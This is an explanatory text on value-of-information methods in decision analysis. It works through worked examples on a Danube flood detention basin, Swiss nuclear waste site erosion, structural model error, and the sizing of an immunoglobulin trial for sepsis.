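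Suppose a program simulates 10,000 of the coin bets, each with one bias and one toss. If it picks the better option separately in every run, the estimate is £45, as before. If the analyst first averages the payoff over all the runs with the same bias, the averages will be close to £60 and −£40, and choosing after that gives an estimate close to £20. Both calculations use the same runs and differ only in the order of averaging and choosing.

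M can take any value, so no two runs of the barrier model share one exactly. The analyst therefore uses regression to fit a smooth curve for each barrier through runs with similar values, then finds the highest curve at every sampled M and compares it with the curve for barrier 2. Straub and colleagues calculated their EVPPIs this way from 100,000 runs, fitting a separate local line around each point. They used the curves only to pick the barrier and took the utilities from the original runs, so an error in a curve matters only if it leads to the wrong choice. In principle, they could have left the load in the model and used the regression to average over it. The answers would have been the same, but the points would have scattered much more widely around the curves.

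The curve has to be smooth enough not to pass through every point. Otherwise the noise in each run would be counted as knowledge, bringing back the overstatement that comes from using a single inner draw. Fitting also becomes harder as the number of quantities in φ grows, and for the EVPM, φ includes every epistemic quantity. According to Fang and colleagues, the error from the regression is difficult to determine. In their tests, one common type of regression gave biased answers when the group of inputs was large and highly correlated, and multilevel simulation did better in those cases.

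Regression has nevertheless become the usual tool for most purposes. *voi for Value of Information calculation*, Jackson's guide to a free software package, describes two nested loops as generally too slow for realistic models. The package uses regression by default to calculate the EVPPI. It fits sums of smooth curves for groups of up to four inputs and uses Gaussian process regression, a more flexible method, for larger groups.

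### Past floods as data

The same technique gives the value of an actual data set. Suppose the planner could buy n past records of the load. These are not the load that the barrier will face, but they come from the same distribution and so carry information about M. For every run of the model, Straub and colleagues take the value of M in that run, simulate n past loads from it, and condense them into one number,

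Z = exp(−S₁) + exp(−S₂) + … + exp(−Sₙ).

For this distribution, Z is a sufficient statistic, so it contains all the information in the records about M. Regressing the utility of each barrier on Z instead of M therefore gives the EVSI of the n records.

The EVSI rises with n but cannot exceed €336,000, the EVPPI of M, which it approaches, because the records give information about M and nothing else in the model. One record gives about as much information about M as the planner already has, so ten would reduce the standard deviation of M from 1 to roughly 0.3. Each further record adds less. An archive that costs €400,000 is not worth buying however many centuries it covers, even though it costs less than half the EVPM.

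Recent medical work follows the same pattern. In an example from *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026), the EVSI of a trial is about £97 per patient with 20 patients in each arm, and rises as the trial grows towards a limit of about £329, the EVPPI of the treatment effect. *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) and *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information for Observational Studies* (2026) both use regression on summaries of simulated data. For the summaries, they recommend sufficient statistics where these exist, and otherwise the estimates a researcher would compute from the real data. Because patients drop out of trials, the missing-data paper simulates data sets with realistic gaps. A planner could do the same for a river gauge that failed in some of the years on record.

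## A Danube flood basin and a Swiss nuclear waste site: when more research would not change the choice

The three barriers were an invented example, but Straub and colleagues applied the same measures to two real projects, a flood detention basin in Bavaria and the search for a nuclear waste repository in Switzerland. The forecasts in both cases are very uncertain, but learning the true values of some of the uncertain quantities would be worth almost nothing to the decision-maker. At the Swiss sites, this is true of all of them.

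### A detention basin on the Danube

A detention basin is land that engineers flood when a river is high, to lower the water level downstream. Planners have identified several possible locations along the Bavarian Danube, and Straub and colleagues use a model of flood damage to examine one of them. They analyse a hypothetical choice between building this basin and building nothing, and their results come from an intermediate version of the model.

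The model has hundreds of aleatoric quantities, including flood scenarios from a climate simulation and the performance of each section of dike. Straub and colleagues discuss three of its 14 epistemic quantities in detail: the height of the dike crests; the discharge coefficient, which determines how much water escapes through a breach; and indirect damage, such as lost business, which the model treats as a proportion of direct damage. They drew 200 sets of epistemic values in the outer loop and averaged over 3,600 sets of chance outcomes for each set, which makes 720,000 combinations.

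The inner loop gives D(θ, a), the average damage from one relevant flood, for epistemic values θ and option a. The total risk over the lifetime of the basin is then

R(θ, a) = [1 − (1 + r)⁻ᵀ] ÷ r × λ × D(θ, a).

Here λ is the frequency of relevant floods, 0.02 a year (one every fifty years on average), T is the lifetime of 100 years, and r is the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the planner marks down future benefits. At a discount rate of 2 per cent, the part of the formula before λ is 43.1, so preventing €1 of damage every year for a century is worth €43.10 today.

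On average, the basin reduces the total risk by €48.5 million, or about €56 million for each relevant flood before discounting. Building and maintaining it costs €41.8 million. The expected net benefit is €6.8 million (the difference is due to rounding), so a planner who has to decide now should build it.

| Quantity | EVPPI | First-order Sobol' index |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage | €215,000 | 0.34 |
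| Height of dike crests | €200 | 0.05 |
| Discharge coefficient | €0 | 0.01 |

Since the planner already intends to build, information can help only by showing that the basin would lose money. A study of indirect damage could show this if it found that the damage was low, because the basin would then prevent less damage than expected. Such a study could be worth up to €215,000. Measuring the dikes would be worth at most €200, less than a surveyor would charge, and measuring the discharge coefficient would not change the decision.

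### Influence on a forecast and influence on a decision

The last column of the table contains the measure that modellers more often use to rank uncertain inputs. The first-order Sobol' index, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is the share of the variance of a model's output that would disappear, on average, if someone learned one input. For an output Y and an input φ,

S(φ) = Var( E[ Y | φ ] ) ÷ Var(Y).

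The numerator is the same kind of term as the epistemic part of the coin's variance. Here Y is the basin's net benefit, so learning the indirect damage would remove about a third of the forecast's epistemic variance.

A Sobol' index has no units, so it cannot be compared with the price of a study. It also doesn't reflect how far the forecast is from the point where the decision would change. The Sobol' index for the dike crests is about a seventh of the index for indirect damage, but their EVPPI is only about a thousandth as large.

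A rough calculation explains the gap. Let m be the expected net benefit, and suppose that learning a quantity would shift it by an amount that follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. With k = m ÷ s, the value of learning the quantity is

EVPPI = s × [ f(k) − k × P(k) ],

where f(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k, and P(k) is the probability of a value above k. For indirect damage, an EVPPI of €215,000 implies that s is about €5.1 million. The expected net benefit is then only 1.3 standard deviations above zero, and learning the indirect damage would quite often reverse the decision. The Sobol' indices imply that s is about €2 million for the dike crests, which puts zero 3.5 standard deviations away and gives an EVPPI of about €130, close to the reported figure. For the discharge coefficient, zero is nearly eight standard deviations away.

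The two measures agree better when the decision-maker can respond to small amounts of new information. In the version of the barrier example where the designer may choose any mean resistance, Straub and colleagues find Sobol' indices of 30 per cent for the resistance, 26 per cent for the location parameter M and 2 per cent for the cost of failure. The EVPPIs are 47, 39 and 6 per cent of the EVPM, so both measures rank the three inputs in the same order.

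### The same basin at other discount rates

Most of the basin's cost comes at the start, while its benefits are spread over a century, so a higher discount rate lowers the expected net benefit. Straub and colleagues report this benefit at 1 and 2 per cent and find that it reaches zero at about 2.5 per cent. In the table, the net benefit at 3 per cent and the last two information values are estimates from the formulas above.

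| Discount rate | Value today of €1 a year | Expected net benefit | EVPPI of indirect damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €63.03 | €27.7 million | almost €0 |
| 2% | €43.10 | €6.8 million | €215,000 |
| 2.5% | €36.61 | about €0 | about €1.7 million |
| 3% | €31.60 | about −€5 million | about €0.1 million |

At 1 per cent, the basin is such a good investment that no plausible level of indirect damage would make it a bad one. Straub and colleagues obtain a value of zero for information about each of the 14 quantities at this rate, and note that the exact values are slightly above zero but negligible. At 2.5 per cent, building and not building are equally good on present evidence. Information is worth most at this rate because almost any new finding would favour one of the options. At 3 per cent, the planner should not build, but information is still useful because it could show that indirect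 damage is high enough to make the basin worth its cost.

The Sobol' indices are the same at every rate. Changing the rate multiplies all the possible benefits by the same factor, and the model treats the cost as certain, so each quantity keeps its share of the variance. A modeller who looked only at these indices would give the same research advice at 1 per cent as at 2.5 per cent.

The right discount rate is largely a judgement about how much future benefits should count, so hydrologists cannot measure it. An agency deciding whether to pay for a study of indirect damage would therefore need the expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) at each rate the government might adopt.

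### Erosion at three Swiss sites

Switzerland plans to bury its radioactive waste in clay rock deep underground. Nagra, the National Cooperative for the Disposal of Radioactive Waste, narrowed the search to three regions and compared them on 13 criteria. Straub and colleagues, one of whom works at Nagra, analyse only the erosion criterion, which concerns the probability that the rock above the repository will wear away completely within a million years.

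The model includes rivers cutting into the landscape, changes in the local topography, and glaciers carving hollows deep into the rock. Nagra obtained the ranges for the uncertain parameters by questioning experts in a structured way. For each set of parameter values, the model averages over the aleatoric uncertainty and produces a probability of exposure for each region, much as the barrier model produced a probability that water would top the barrier.

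Each region's utility is the negative of its probability of exposure. This assumes that exposure after a million years has no consequences, that exposure before then is equally bad in all three regions, and that differences in construction cost don't matter. Under these assumptions, the best region is Nördlich Lägern, north of Zurich, which Nagra also chose after considering all 13 criteria. Straub and colleagues state that their analysis supports the assessment of erosion and does not reproduce the actual selection procedure.

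Uplift, the average rate at which the rock rises each year, is one of the most influential parameters. Faster uplift clearly raises the probability of exposure in all three regions, so its Sobol' index is large in each. But its information value is zero, because Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability at every rate of uplift. In an invented example, slow uplift gives the three regions exposure probabilities of 2, 1 and 3 in a thousand, and fast uplift gives them 40, 20 and 60 in a thousand. The second region's probability is twenty times higher under fast uplift, but it is still the lowest of the three, so learning the rate would not change the choice.

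A parameter that affects only one region is more likely to change the ranking. One such parameter in the model controls how deeply a glacier can cut into a certain class of rock at Nördlich Lägern. Higher values make that region slightly worse and leave the other two unchanged, but Nördlich Lägern remains the best, apart from some statistical noise at extreme values.

An information value of zero for each factor separately would not rule out further research, since the resistance of barrier 3 had no information value alone but had some in combination with M. Straub and colleagues therefore also examine uplift together with the base level, a reference height that limits how far rivers can cut down. Fast uplift with a low base level gives a high probability of exposure everywhere, but Nördlich Lägern is still the best region for every combination they could assess. They report an information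 value of zero for all the uncertain factors and conclude that more data on the parameters would not change the decision.

Because the utility is a probability, a positive information value would have been a reduction in the chance of exposure. Someone would have had to convert that reduction into money to compare it with the cost of a borehole, but the value was zero, so no conversion was needed.

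### Choosing a site and licensing it

The repository is still being licensed. In September 2026, dpa-AFX's *Schweizer Bericht* (2026) covered an environmental impact report that found the project safe for Switzerland and neighbouring countries. The procedure fell behind schedule in December because Nagra has to supply more documents on construction engineering, according to Baublatt's *Bewilligungsverfahren für Atomendlager in Stadel verzögert sich* (2026). In *Prüfung für geplantes Atommüll-Lager verlängert*, a statement for Greenpeace Switzerland, Anliker (2026) argues that the longer review shows that the question of safe storage is unsolved.

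All of this is consistent with the zero values of information, which apply to the choice among three regions on one criterion. The authorities now have to decide whether a repository in the chosen region is acceptable, and information can have a different value for that decision. Suppose, continuing the invented figures, that a regulator will refuse a licence if the probability of exposure is above 10 in a thousand. In the chosen region, that probability is 1 in a thousand under slow uplift and 20 in a thousand under fast uplift. Knowing the rate of uplift would then settle whether the repository is acceptable, even though it had no value for choosing a region.

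The same applies to the Danube basin. When planners can only choose between one basin and none, knowing the height of the dike crests is worth €200. If they could raise the dikes instead, a survey of the crests might be worth much more.

### Ranges that are too narrow

If an overconfident expert gives too narrow a range for a parameter, the analyst will usually underestimate the value of research on it. The error can be very large when that research seems to have almost no value.

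Suppose the experts on the Danube were overconfident and the effect of each quantity on the net benefit should have twice the standard deviation. The normal approximation then gives:

| Quantity | EVPPI with the original spread | EVPPI with twice the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect damage | €215,000 | about €1.5 million |
| Height of dike crests | about €130 | about €66,000 |
| Discharge coefficient | €0 | about €20 |

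Doubling the spread for the dike crests multiplies the value of information by about five hundred, and a modest survey might then pay for itself. Doubling it for the discharge coefficient makes no practical difference. Although the two original values looked almost equally negligible, only the one for the dike crests depends heavily on the experts' ranges. An analyst can detect this dependence by repeating the calculation with wider ranges, which takes little work once the model exists.

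Widening the ranges matters even more where a distribution has fixed limits. Straub and colleagues use beta distributions for the epistemic quantities in the Danube model, and a beta distribution gives no probability to values outside its limits. If the true value lies outside those limits, the calculation assigns no value to the study that would reveal this.

The number of simulations also matters. With 200 outer draws, an unfavourable combination with a probability of one in a thousand will usually not appear, and the estimated value of information will be zero. If that combination would cost the planner €50 million, the true value of knowing about it in advance would be €50,000.

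Sometimes the evidence supports several distributions. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, warns that committing to one makes the value of information look more precise than the evidence justifies, and recommends reporting the lowest and highest values that the acceptable distributions allow. If even the highest value is below the price of a study, the study is not worth buying under any of those distributions.

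### Errors in the structure of a model

Correct ranges for every input would still not make the model itself correct. Strong, Oakley and Chilcott (2012), in *Managing structural uncertainty in health economic decision models*, write the true quantity of interest, Z, as

Z = f(X) + δ,

where f(X) is the model's output when all its inputs X have their true values, and δ (delta) is the discrepancy, the error that remains. An erosion model that left out an important way for glaciers to carve rock would have a discrepancy even if geologists knew every one of its parameters.

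An analyst who varies only the inputs treats δ as zero. The EVPM is then the value of learning the inputs of a model the analyst assumes is right, and research that exposed a flaw in the model could be worth more. Bojke, Claxton and Palmer (2006), in *Defining and characterising structural uncertainty in decision analytic models*, warn that an inappropriate model structure can invalidate estimates of the value of further research.

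One remedy is to build several models and weight them by how well they fit the data. Strong and colleagues see two difficulties with this in health economics. Analysts usually have no observations of the final outcome that the models predict, such as lifetime costs under each treatment, so they have little to base the weights on. All the models may also be wrong. Both difficulties apply at least as strongly to predicting erosion over the next million years.

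An alternative is to keep one model and estimate how wrong each part of it could be. *Managing Structural Uncertainty in Health Economic Decision Models*, a doctoral thesis (Strong, 2012), does this for a model of doctors prescribing exercise to prevent heart disease, stroke and diabetes. The original model gives an average net benefit of £247 per person and a probability of 0.77 that the policy is worth its cost. Strong adds 48 discrepancy terms, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of about 5 per cent of the quantity it corrects. The average net benefit remains £247, but the 95 per cent interval widens from (−£315, £1,002) to (−£886, £1,444), and the probability that the policy is worth its cost falls to 0.66.

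The discrepancy terms with the largest Sobol' indices all concerned the proportion of people in each state of health, which pointed to a questionable assumption that the proportion of people who keep up their exercise stays constant over time. Strong replaced it with a gradual decline, and the average net benefit fell to £71. Because each discrepancy term had an average of zero, the terms did not show that the original estimate was too high.

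### The value of a better model

Ranking discrepancies by their Sobol' indices can give a high rank to an error that has a large effect on the forecast but does not change the decision. Strong and Oakley (2014), in *When is a model good enough?*, therefore treat the discrepancies as epistemic quantities and calculate their joint EVPPI. They interpret this figure loosely as an upper bound on the expected value of model improvement, the gain from replacing the present model with a better one. A real improvement would usually be worth less, because a more detailed model brings new uncertain inputs.

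Strong's thesis works through an example that compares one drug for HIV with a combination of two. The model moves patients between four states of health over twenty years, with fixed probabilities of moving from one state to another. Strong considers three ways in which this could be wrong: the risk of death may rise over time, the effect of the second drug may fade, or a patient's future may depend on their earlier states as well as the present one. The model is old and no longer credible as medicine, but it serves to illustrate the method. If a health service will pay £12,000 for a year of life, the results per patient are:

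| Possible error | Cost per year of life gained | Value of learning the discrepancies | Value of learning everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £11,749 | – | £365 |
| Risk of death rises | £11,769 | £8 | £402 |
| Effect of the second drug fades | £12,409 | £110 | £333 |
| Patient's history matters | £11,744 | £699 | £957 |

If the risk of death rises, a better model could gain at most about £8 per patient, so the simple one is good enough for this decision. If the patient's history may matter, nearly three quarters of the total value comes from the model's structure, which an analyst who examined only the inputs would miss.

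If the effect fades, the combination costs more than £12,000 for each year of life gained, so the single drug is the better choice on average. The total value of information falls slightly, even though the analyst has allowed for a new source of uncertainty. Allowing for structural error can therefore raise or lower the value of research, depending on whether it moves the estimate towards the threshold or away from it.

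Strong deliberately set the price of a year of life at £12,000, close to the point where the two treatments are equally good. At £30,000, all the values of information are negligible, including those for the discrepancies, so the advice to collect no more data holds even after allowing for these structural errors.

The same test could apply to the Swiss result. An error that affects all three regions alike, such as a wrong assumption about how often glaciers will return, might change every probability of exposure without changing the ranking. An error confined to Nördlich Lägern would be more serious, but whether it could change the choice depends on how far that region is ahead of the next best.

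The main weakness of the method is that someone has to estimate how large the errors might be, usually without data. Strong accepts that this is hard, and the result can depend heavily on the estimate. For the Danube basin, suppose that the model's estimate of the benefits contains a structural error that averages zero. If the error's standard deviation is 5 per cent of the €48.5 million, the value of learning the error is about €2,000 under the normal approximation. At 10 per cent, it is about €180,000, nearly as much as the value of learning the indirect damage. The planner would have to judge which percentage is closer to the truth before deciding whether to improve the model. Comparing the model's predictions with the damage from past floods could help.

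## A trial of immunoglobulin for sepsis: from an upper bound to a sample size

At the Swiss sites, better data could not have changed the choice of region. The British National Health Service (NHS) faced a much closer decision about a treatment for sepsis, in which an infection causes inflammation throughout the body and, in severe cases, organ failure. Intravenous immunoglobulin (IVIG), a scarce product made from antibodies in donated blood, might reduce deaths. Doctors have proposed it since the 1980s, and most reviewers of the existing small trials have called for a large one.

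Before paying for a large trial, the National Institute for Health Research, a public research funder, asked whether the trial would be worth its cost. The answer appeared first in a technical report, *An evaluation of the feasibility, cost and value of information* (Soares, Welton and colleagues, 2012), and then in a journal article, *Intravenous immunoglobulin for severe sepsis and septic shock* (Soares, Welton and colleagues, 2014).

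### Net benefit for the average patient

Health economists measure health in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in full health. To compare health with money, they choose a cost-effectiveness threshold λ (lambda), the most that the health service will pay for one QALY. If a treatment gives the average patient Q QALYs at a cost of C, then

net benefit = λ × Q − C.

The 2021 guide by Jackson and colleagues gives a threshold of around £20,000 to £30,000 for the NHS. Soares and colleagues use a threshold of £20,000 to calculate the value of research.

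In the best-fitting analysis, the average patient has 3.90 QALYs at a cost of £45,593 with standard care, and 4.35 QALYs at a cost of £54,901 with IVIG added. Each extra QALY therefore costs £20,850. Adding IVIG lowers net benefit by about £380 per patient at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY, and raises it by about £4,100 at £30,000. The immunoglobulin accounts for £5,539 of the extra cost, and much of the rest is later care for people who would otherwise have died.

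Individual patients' outcomes differ widely from these averages. With standard care, 40.6 per cent die in hospital, and nobody can foresee exactly which ones, so for this decision the variation among patients is aleatoric. Soares and colleagues estimated that average from 26,249 patients, with a 95 per cent interval of 40.0 to 41.2 per cent, so very little epistemic uncertainty about it remains. A health service choosing one policy for everybody needs to know only the averages. Variation among patients affects the value of research indirectly, by making the averages harder to estimate from a small trial.

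### Seventeen trials and five estimates

The effect of IVIG on deaths is much less certain. Soares and colleagues found 17 randomised trials, most of them small, and combined their results using odds ratios. An odds ratio is the odds of death with a treatment divided by the odds without it. If the ratio were 0.75, IVIG would lower hospital deaths from 40.6 per cent to about 34 per cent.

The trials disagreed by more than chance would explain, and their pattern suggested that some unfavourable results had never been published. The analysts therefore pooled them in five ways:

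- The best-fitting model assumes that the trials share one true effect after an adjustment for how long treatment lasted. Its estimate is for three days of treatment, compared with albumin, a blood protein that some trials used as a placebo.
- A random-effects model makes no adjustment and assumes that the true effect differs from trial to trial.
- Another random-effects model adjusts for a quality score from 0 to 5 and predicts the effect in a trial with the top score.
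- The last two adjust for the size of the trials. One predicts the effect in a trial with 339 patients in an arm (a treatment group), the largest in the data, and the other predicts it in an infinitely large trial.

The clinical advisers saw no clear reason why the length of treatment should matter, so it remained unclear which model to believe, even though one fit the data best. The average gains in the table are calculated from the published costs and QALYs. Soares and colleagues, like other health economists, call the EVPM "EVPI".

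| Model | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Average gain from IVIG | EVPM per patient | EVPM over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three days of treatment | 0.75 (0.58–0.96) | −£380 | £1,377 | £393 million |
| Random effects | 0.68 (0.16–1.83) | £2,740 | £3,563 | £1,017 million |
| Top quality score | 0.83 (0.18–2.13) | £15 | £4,791 | £1,367 million |
| 339 patients in an arm | 0.92 (0.23–2.10) | −£2,370 | £3,146 | £898 million |
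| Infinitely large trial | 1.27 (0.25–3.17) | −£7,200 | £2,113 | £603 million |

The choice of model changes both the preferred treatment and the value of research. The EVPM is highest for the model with the highest quality score, where the two options are nearly equal and the interval is wide. The options are also nearly equal in the best-fitting model, but its EVPM is the lowest because the interval is much narrower. Soares and colleagues advise caution with the estimate for an infinitely large trial, which extrapolates far beyond the data.

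### From one patient to a population

To scale these values up to all future patients, Soares and colleagues estimate that 33,160 people a year in the UK develop severe sepsis, and assume that new information would remain useful for ten years. They discount later patients at 3.5 per cent a year. The published totals match a sum in which the first year is not discounted:

33,160 × (1 + 1/1.035 + 1/1.035² + … + 1/1.035⁹) ≈ 285,400 patients.

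Multiplying £1,377 by this number gives the £393 million. The ten years are an assumption, and if a new drug replaced IVIG after five, the same £1,377 per patient would total only about £213 million.

The EVPPI indicates which kinds of study could be worthwhile:

| What a study would settle | Three days of treatment | Top quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of IVIG on deaths | £174 million | £1,022 million |
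| Long-term costs of survivors | £250 million | £349 million |
| Quality of life of survivors | £8 million | £39 million |
| Long-term mortality | £0 | £15 million |
| Hospital mortality with standard care | £0 | £2 million |

In the best-fitting model, the most valuable thing to learn is how much survivors' long-term care costs the NHS. IVIG almost certainly saves lives in this model, so the main doubt is whether the extra years of life cost too much. Researchers could estimate the long-term costs by linking existing databases, which would cost much less than a trial. But in both models that adjust for trial size, learning these costs is worth little or nothing, because IVIG's average gain is too far below zero for them to reverse the decision. Learning IVIG's effect on deaths has a high value in all five models, and a randomised trial is the best way to measure it.

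### How much a trial can teach

No trial reveals the effect exactly. For two treatments and normal distributions, the EVSI of a trial follows in four steps.

Let b be the average gain in net benefit per patient from the new treatment. The prior for b is normal, with mean m and standard deviation τ (tau). The net benefits of individual patients have standard deviation σ (sigma) in each arm, and the trial has n patients per arm.

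1. The difference between the averages of the two arms is an estimate of b. The error in this estimate has a variance of 2σ²/n.
2. By Bayes' rule, the posterior mean is w × (trial result) + (1 − w) × m, where w = n ÷ (n + n₀) and n₀ = 2σ² ÷ τ². A trial with n₀ patients per arm therefore counts exactly as much as the prior.
3. Before the trial, the posterior mean is itself uncertain. By the law of total variance, it has a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s = τ√w.
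4. If m is positive, the health service should adopt the treatment now, and the trial helps only if the posterior mean falls below zero. The service can then avoid the expected loss. Averaging this saving over all possible results gives

EVSI = s × [ f(k) − k × P(k) ], with k = |m| ÷ s.

This is the EVPPI formula from the Danube example, with f(k) and P(k) defined as before, except that s is smaller than τ because a trial does not reveal b exactly. A negative m gives the same result, since the trial then helps only by showing that the treatment is better than expected.

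As the trial grows, w approaches 1 and s approaches τ. Variation among patients affects w and s only through n₀. Doubling σ makes n₀ four times as large, so the trial needs four times as many patients to reduce uncertainty about the average by the same amount. Greater initial uncertainty about the average lowers n₀, because each patient's result then changes the estimate by more.

With N future patients, a fixed cost F and a cost of c for each participant, the net benefit of the trial is

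ENBS(n) = N × EVSI(n) − F − 2n × c.

### Choosing a size

Suppose a new treatment has an expected gain of £500 per patient, with a prior standard deviation of £1,000. Patients' net benefits have a standard deviation of £10,000. The decision will affect 50,000 future patients, and a trial costs £2 million plus £4,000 per participant. Then n₀ is 2 × 10,000² ÷ 1,000² = 200 patients per arm.

With 200 per arm, w is therefore one half, s is £1,000 × √0.5 = £707, and k is 500 ÷ 707 = 0.707. The EVSI is £707 × (0.3107 − 0.707 × 0.2398), which is about £100 per patient or £5 million in total. The trial costs £3.6 million, which leaves £1.4 million. The same calculation for other sizes gives:

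| Patients per arm | EVSI per patient | EVSI in total | Cost of trial | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £30 | £1.5 million | £2.4 million | −£0.9 million |
| 100 | £62 | £3.1 million | £2.8 million | £0.3 million |
| 200 | £100 | £5.0 million | £3.6 million | £1.4 million |
| 310 | £123 | £6.1 million | £4.5 million | £1.7 million |
| 400 | £135 | £6.7 million | £5.2 million | £1.5 million |
| 800 | £161 | £8.1 million | £8.4 million | −£0.3 million |

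Perfect knowledge of the average gain would be worth £198 per patient, or £9.9 million in total. Every trial in the table would cost much less than that, but the smallest and the largest would still cost more than their results are worth.

The best size is about 310 patients per arm. At that size, one more pair of patients adds about £8,000 to the total EVSI and costs £8,000. The fixed cost of £2 million affects whether the trial is worth running, but not its best size. For this reason, *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* leaves fixed costs out of the calculation when a study has to take place anyway.

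Trialists more often choose a sample size that gives a high probability of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gain of £500 at the usual 5 per cent level, this trial would need about 6,280 patients per arm and cost about £52 million, over five times the value of knowing the average gain exactly. The significance test does not depend on how many people the decision affects or how much they would lose from a mistake.

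### Why the first few patients may teach almost nothing of value

Each further pair of patients in the invented trial adds more to its EVSI than the pair before, until the trial has about 35 patients per arm, and less after that. For all 50,000 future patients together, a trial with a single pair is worth less than a penny, one with five patients per arm about £1,400, one with ten £41,000, and one with 20 £305,000.

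With one patient per arm, the standard deviation of the posterior mean is only about £71. The health service would reject the treatment only if the result lowered the expected gain from £500 to below zero, a shift of about seven standard deviations, so almost any result would leave the decision unchanged. Larger trials can shift the estimate further, and once a reversal is reasonably likely, each extra pair of patients adds a lot to the trial's expected value.

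This happens because one option starts ahead. If the expected gain were zero, even a slight shift would determine which option to choose, and the first pair would be worth about £1.4 million, more than any later pair.

Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces the observation that information need not have diminishing returns to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984. Their theorem covered only finitely many states and signals. *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives conditions for the same effect in a general setting. Whitmeyer also shows that the result depends on how one measures the amount of information. Here the measure is the number of patients, since that is what the funder pays for.

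*Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* (Frazier and Powell, 2010) examines the consequences for someone with a fixed research budget. Frazier and Powell find that the value of information is "eventually concave", meaning that returns diminish once each option has been measured enough times. Before that point, spreading a budget too thinly can waste it. They also show that with many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to measure all of them equally.

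Suppose there are ten untested drugs, each expected to be £500 worse than standard care, with the same standard deviations as before. A funder can afford to enrol 100 pairs of patients. Ten trials of ten pairs each are worth at most £8 per future patient, because none is likely to overturn the preference for standard care. One trial of 100 pairs on a single drug is worth £62.

The problem doesn't arise when the task is to estimate the average gain under a squared-error penalty. The EVSI is then the expected reduction in variance, τ² × n ÷ (n + n₀), and each pair adds less than the one before. Bikhchandani and Mamer (2013), in *Decreasing Marginal Value of Information Under Symmetric Loss*, also restrict the type of loss, because plausible general claims about diminishing value are false.

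Small studies can also be useful if others will follow. *Free Information Acquisition*, an experimental study of people who buy information, explains that a small amount of information is worth more when the buyer knows more will arrive. If a trial with 200 patients per arm were going to happen anyway, adding five more to each arm would be worth about £68,000, compared with £1,400 for a trial with only five per arm.

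### The best size for the sepsis trial

Soares and colleagues applied this method to the sepsis trial. They assumed a fixed cost of £2 million, £2,000 for each participant and £5,500 more for each one who received IVIG. An additional pair therefore costs £9,500. In the best-fitting model, the results are:

| Patients per arm | EVSI per patient | EVSI in total | ENBS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | £114 | £33 million | £30 million |
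| 200 | £287 | £82 million | £78 million |
| 500 | £416 | £119 million | £112 million |
| 1,000 | £498 | £142 million | £131 million |
| 2,000 | £552 | £157 million | £136 million |
| 5,000 | £589 | £168 million | £119 million |

The ENBS reaches its maximum of £137 million at 1,900 patients per arm. Even a very small trial would be worth more than it cost, because the two options have nearly equal expected net benefit and more than 250,000 patients would benefit. If the cost per participant rose from £2,000 to £35,000, the best trial size would fall to 500 patients per arm.

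With an average gain of −£380, a prior standard deviation of about £1,965 and an n₀ of 400, the four-step formula comes within 2 per cent of every published EVSI. On this reading, the existing evidence in the best-fitting model is as informative as one new trial with about 400 patients in each arm.

The other models give the trial an even higher net benefit, and most of them favour a smaller one:

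| Model | Best size per arm | ENBS |
|---|---|---|
| Three days of treatment | 1,900 | £137 million |
| Random effects | 1,200 | £687 million |
| Top quality score | 800 | £1,011 million |
| 339 patients in an arm | 900 | £606 million |
| Infinitely large trial | 800 | £365 million |

The exact trial size matters less than these differences suggest. If the best-fitting model is right, a trial with 800 patients per arm would lose about £12 million of the possible £137 million. If the model with the top quality score is right, a trial with 1,900 per arm would lose about £10 million of the possible £1,011 million.

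### Whether more data can remove the differences between trials

The high values in the four random-effects models depend on how the analysts treated the variation between trials. *Technical description of decision model and methods* (Soares, 2012), an appendix to the technical report, uses the predictive distribution of a random-effects model as its prior. This distribution describes the effect in a new setting, so it includes both the uncertainty about the average effect across trials and the spread of individual trials around that average. Under this prior, a large new trial can remove both.

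The model with the top quality score gives an interval nearly five times as wide as the best-fitting model does, on the log odds ratio scale. By the same measure as before, the evidence from all 17 trials would then be equivalent to only about 20 patients per arm. A trial with 800 per arm would provide far more information than that, and its value would be nearly all of the £1,022 million.

Whether this is reasonable depends on what causes the differences. If they come from the product, the dose or poor blinding, a new trial could use one product and dose with proper blinding, and the NHS could then use the same product and dose. The effect under those conditions is a single unknown number that a large trial would estimate precisely, so the spread between earlier trials reflects epistemic uncertainty. But if the effect differs among hospitals for reasons that will persist, a single national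 policy depends on the average over all hospitals, and a trial in one hospital reveals little about the others.

Suppose a treatment has an expected gain of zero, with a standard deviation of £400 for the average effect and £900 for the differences between hospitals. A very large trial in one hospital is worth £393 per patient to that hospital, but only £65 per patient to a health service choosing one policy for the whole country. Running the trial in 20 hospitals raises its national value to £143 per patient, close to the £160 that knowing the average effect would be worth, which is one reason to recruit from many centres.

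*Use of a random effects meta‐analysis in the design and analysis* (Jones, Ades and colleagues, 2018) argues that the random-effects average is rarely what a trialist wants to estimate and is not generally a suitable prior. This supports the broader distribution in the sepsis study, but it does not show that all of the spread is reducible. For sepsis, nobody knew what had caused the spread.

### The trial that nobody recommended

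Despite these figures, Soares and colleagues wrote that they were "unable to recommend" the trial. The calculation assumes that researchers know which treatment to test, but the evidence did not establish the right dose, duration or timing. The advisers also found little evidence about how IVIG works in sepsis. A large trial of the wrong regimen could cost about £20 million without showing whether a better regimen works.

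They recommended research into the mechanism first, then dose-finding studies, and separate work on patients' long-term survival, quality of life and costs. The value calculation would then be repeated with the new evidence. They also wanted the designers of any large trial to review how patients with sepsis differ genetically, biochemically and clinically. A small dosing study might never change NHS practice on its own, but it could make a later trial much more useful.

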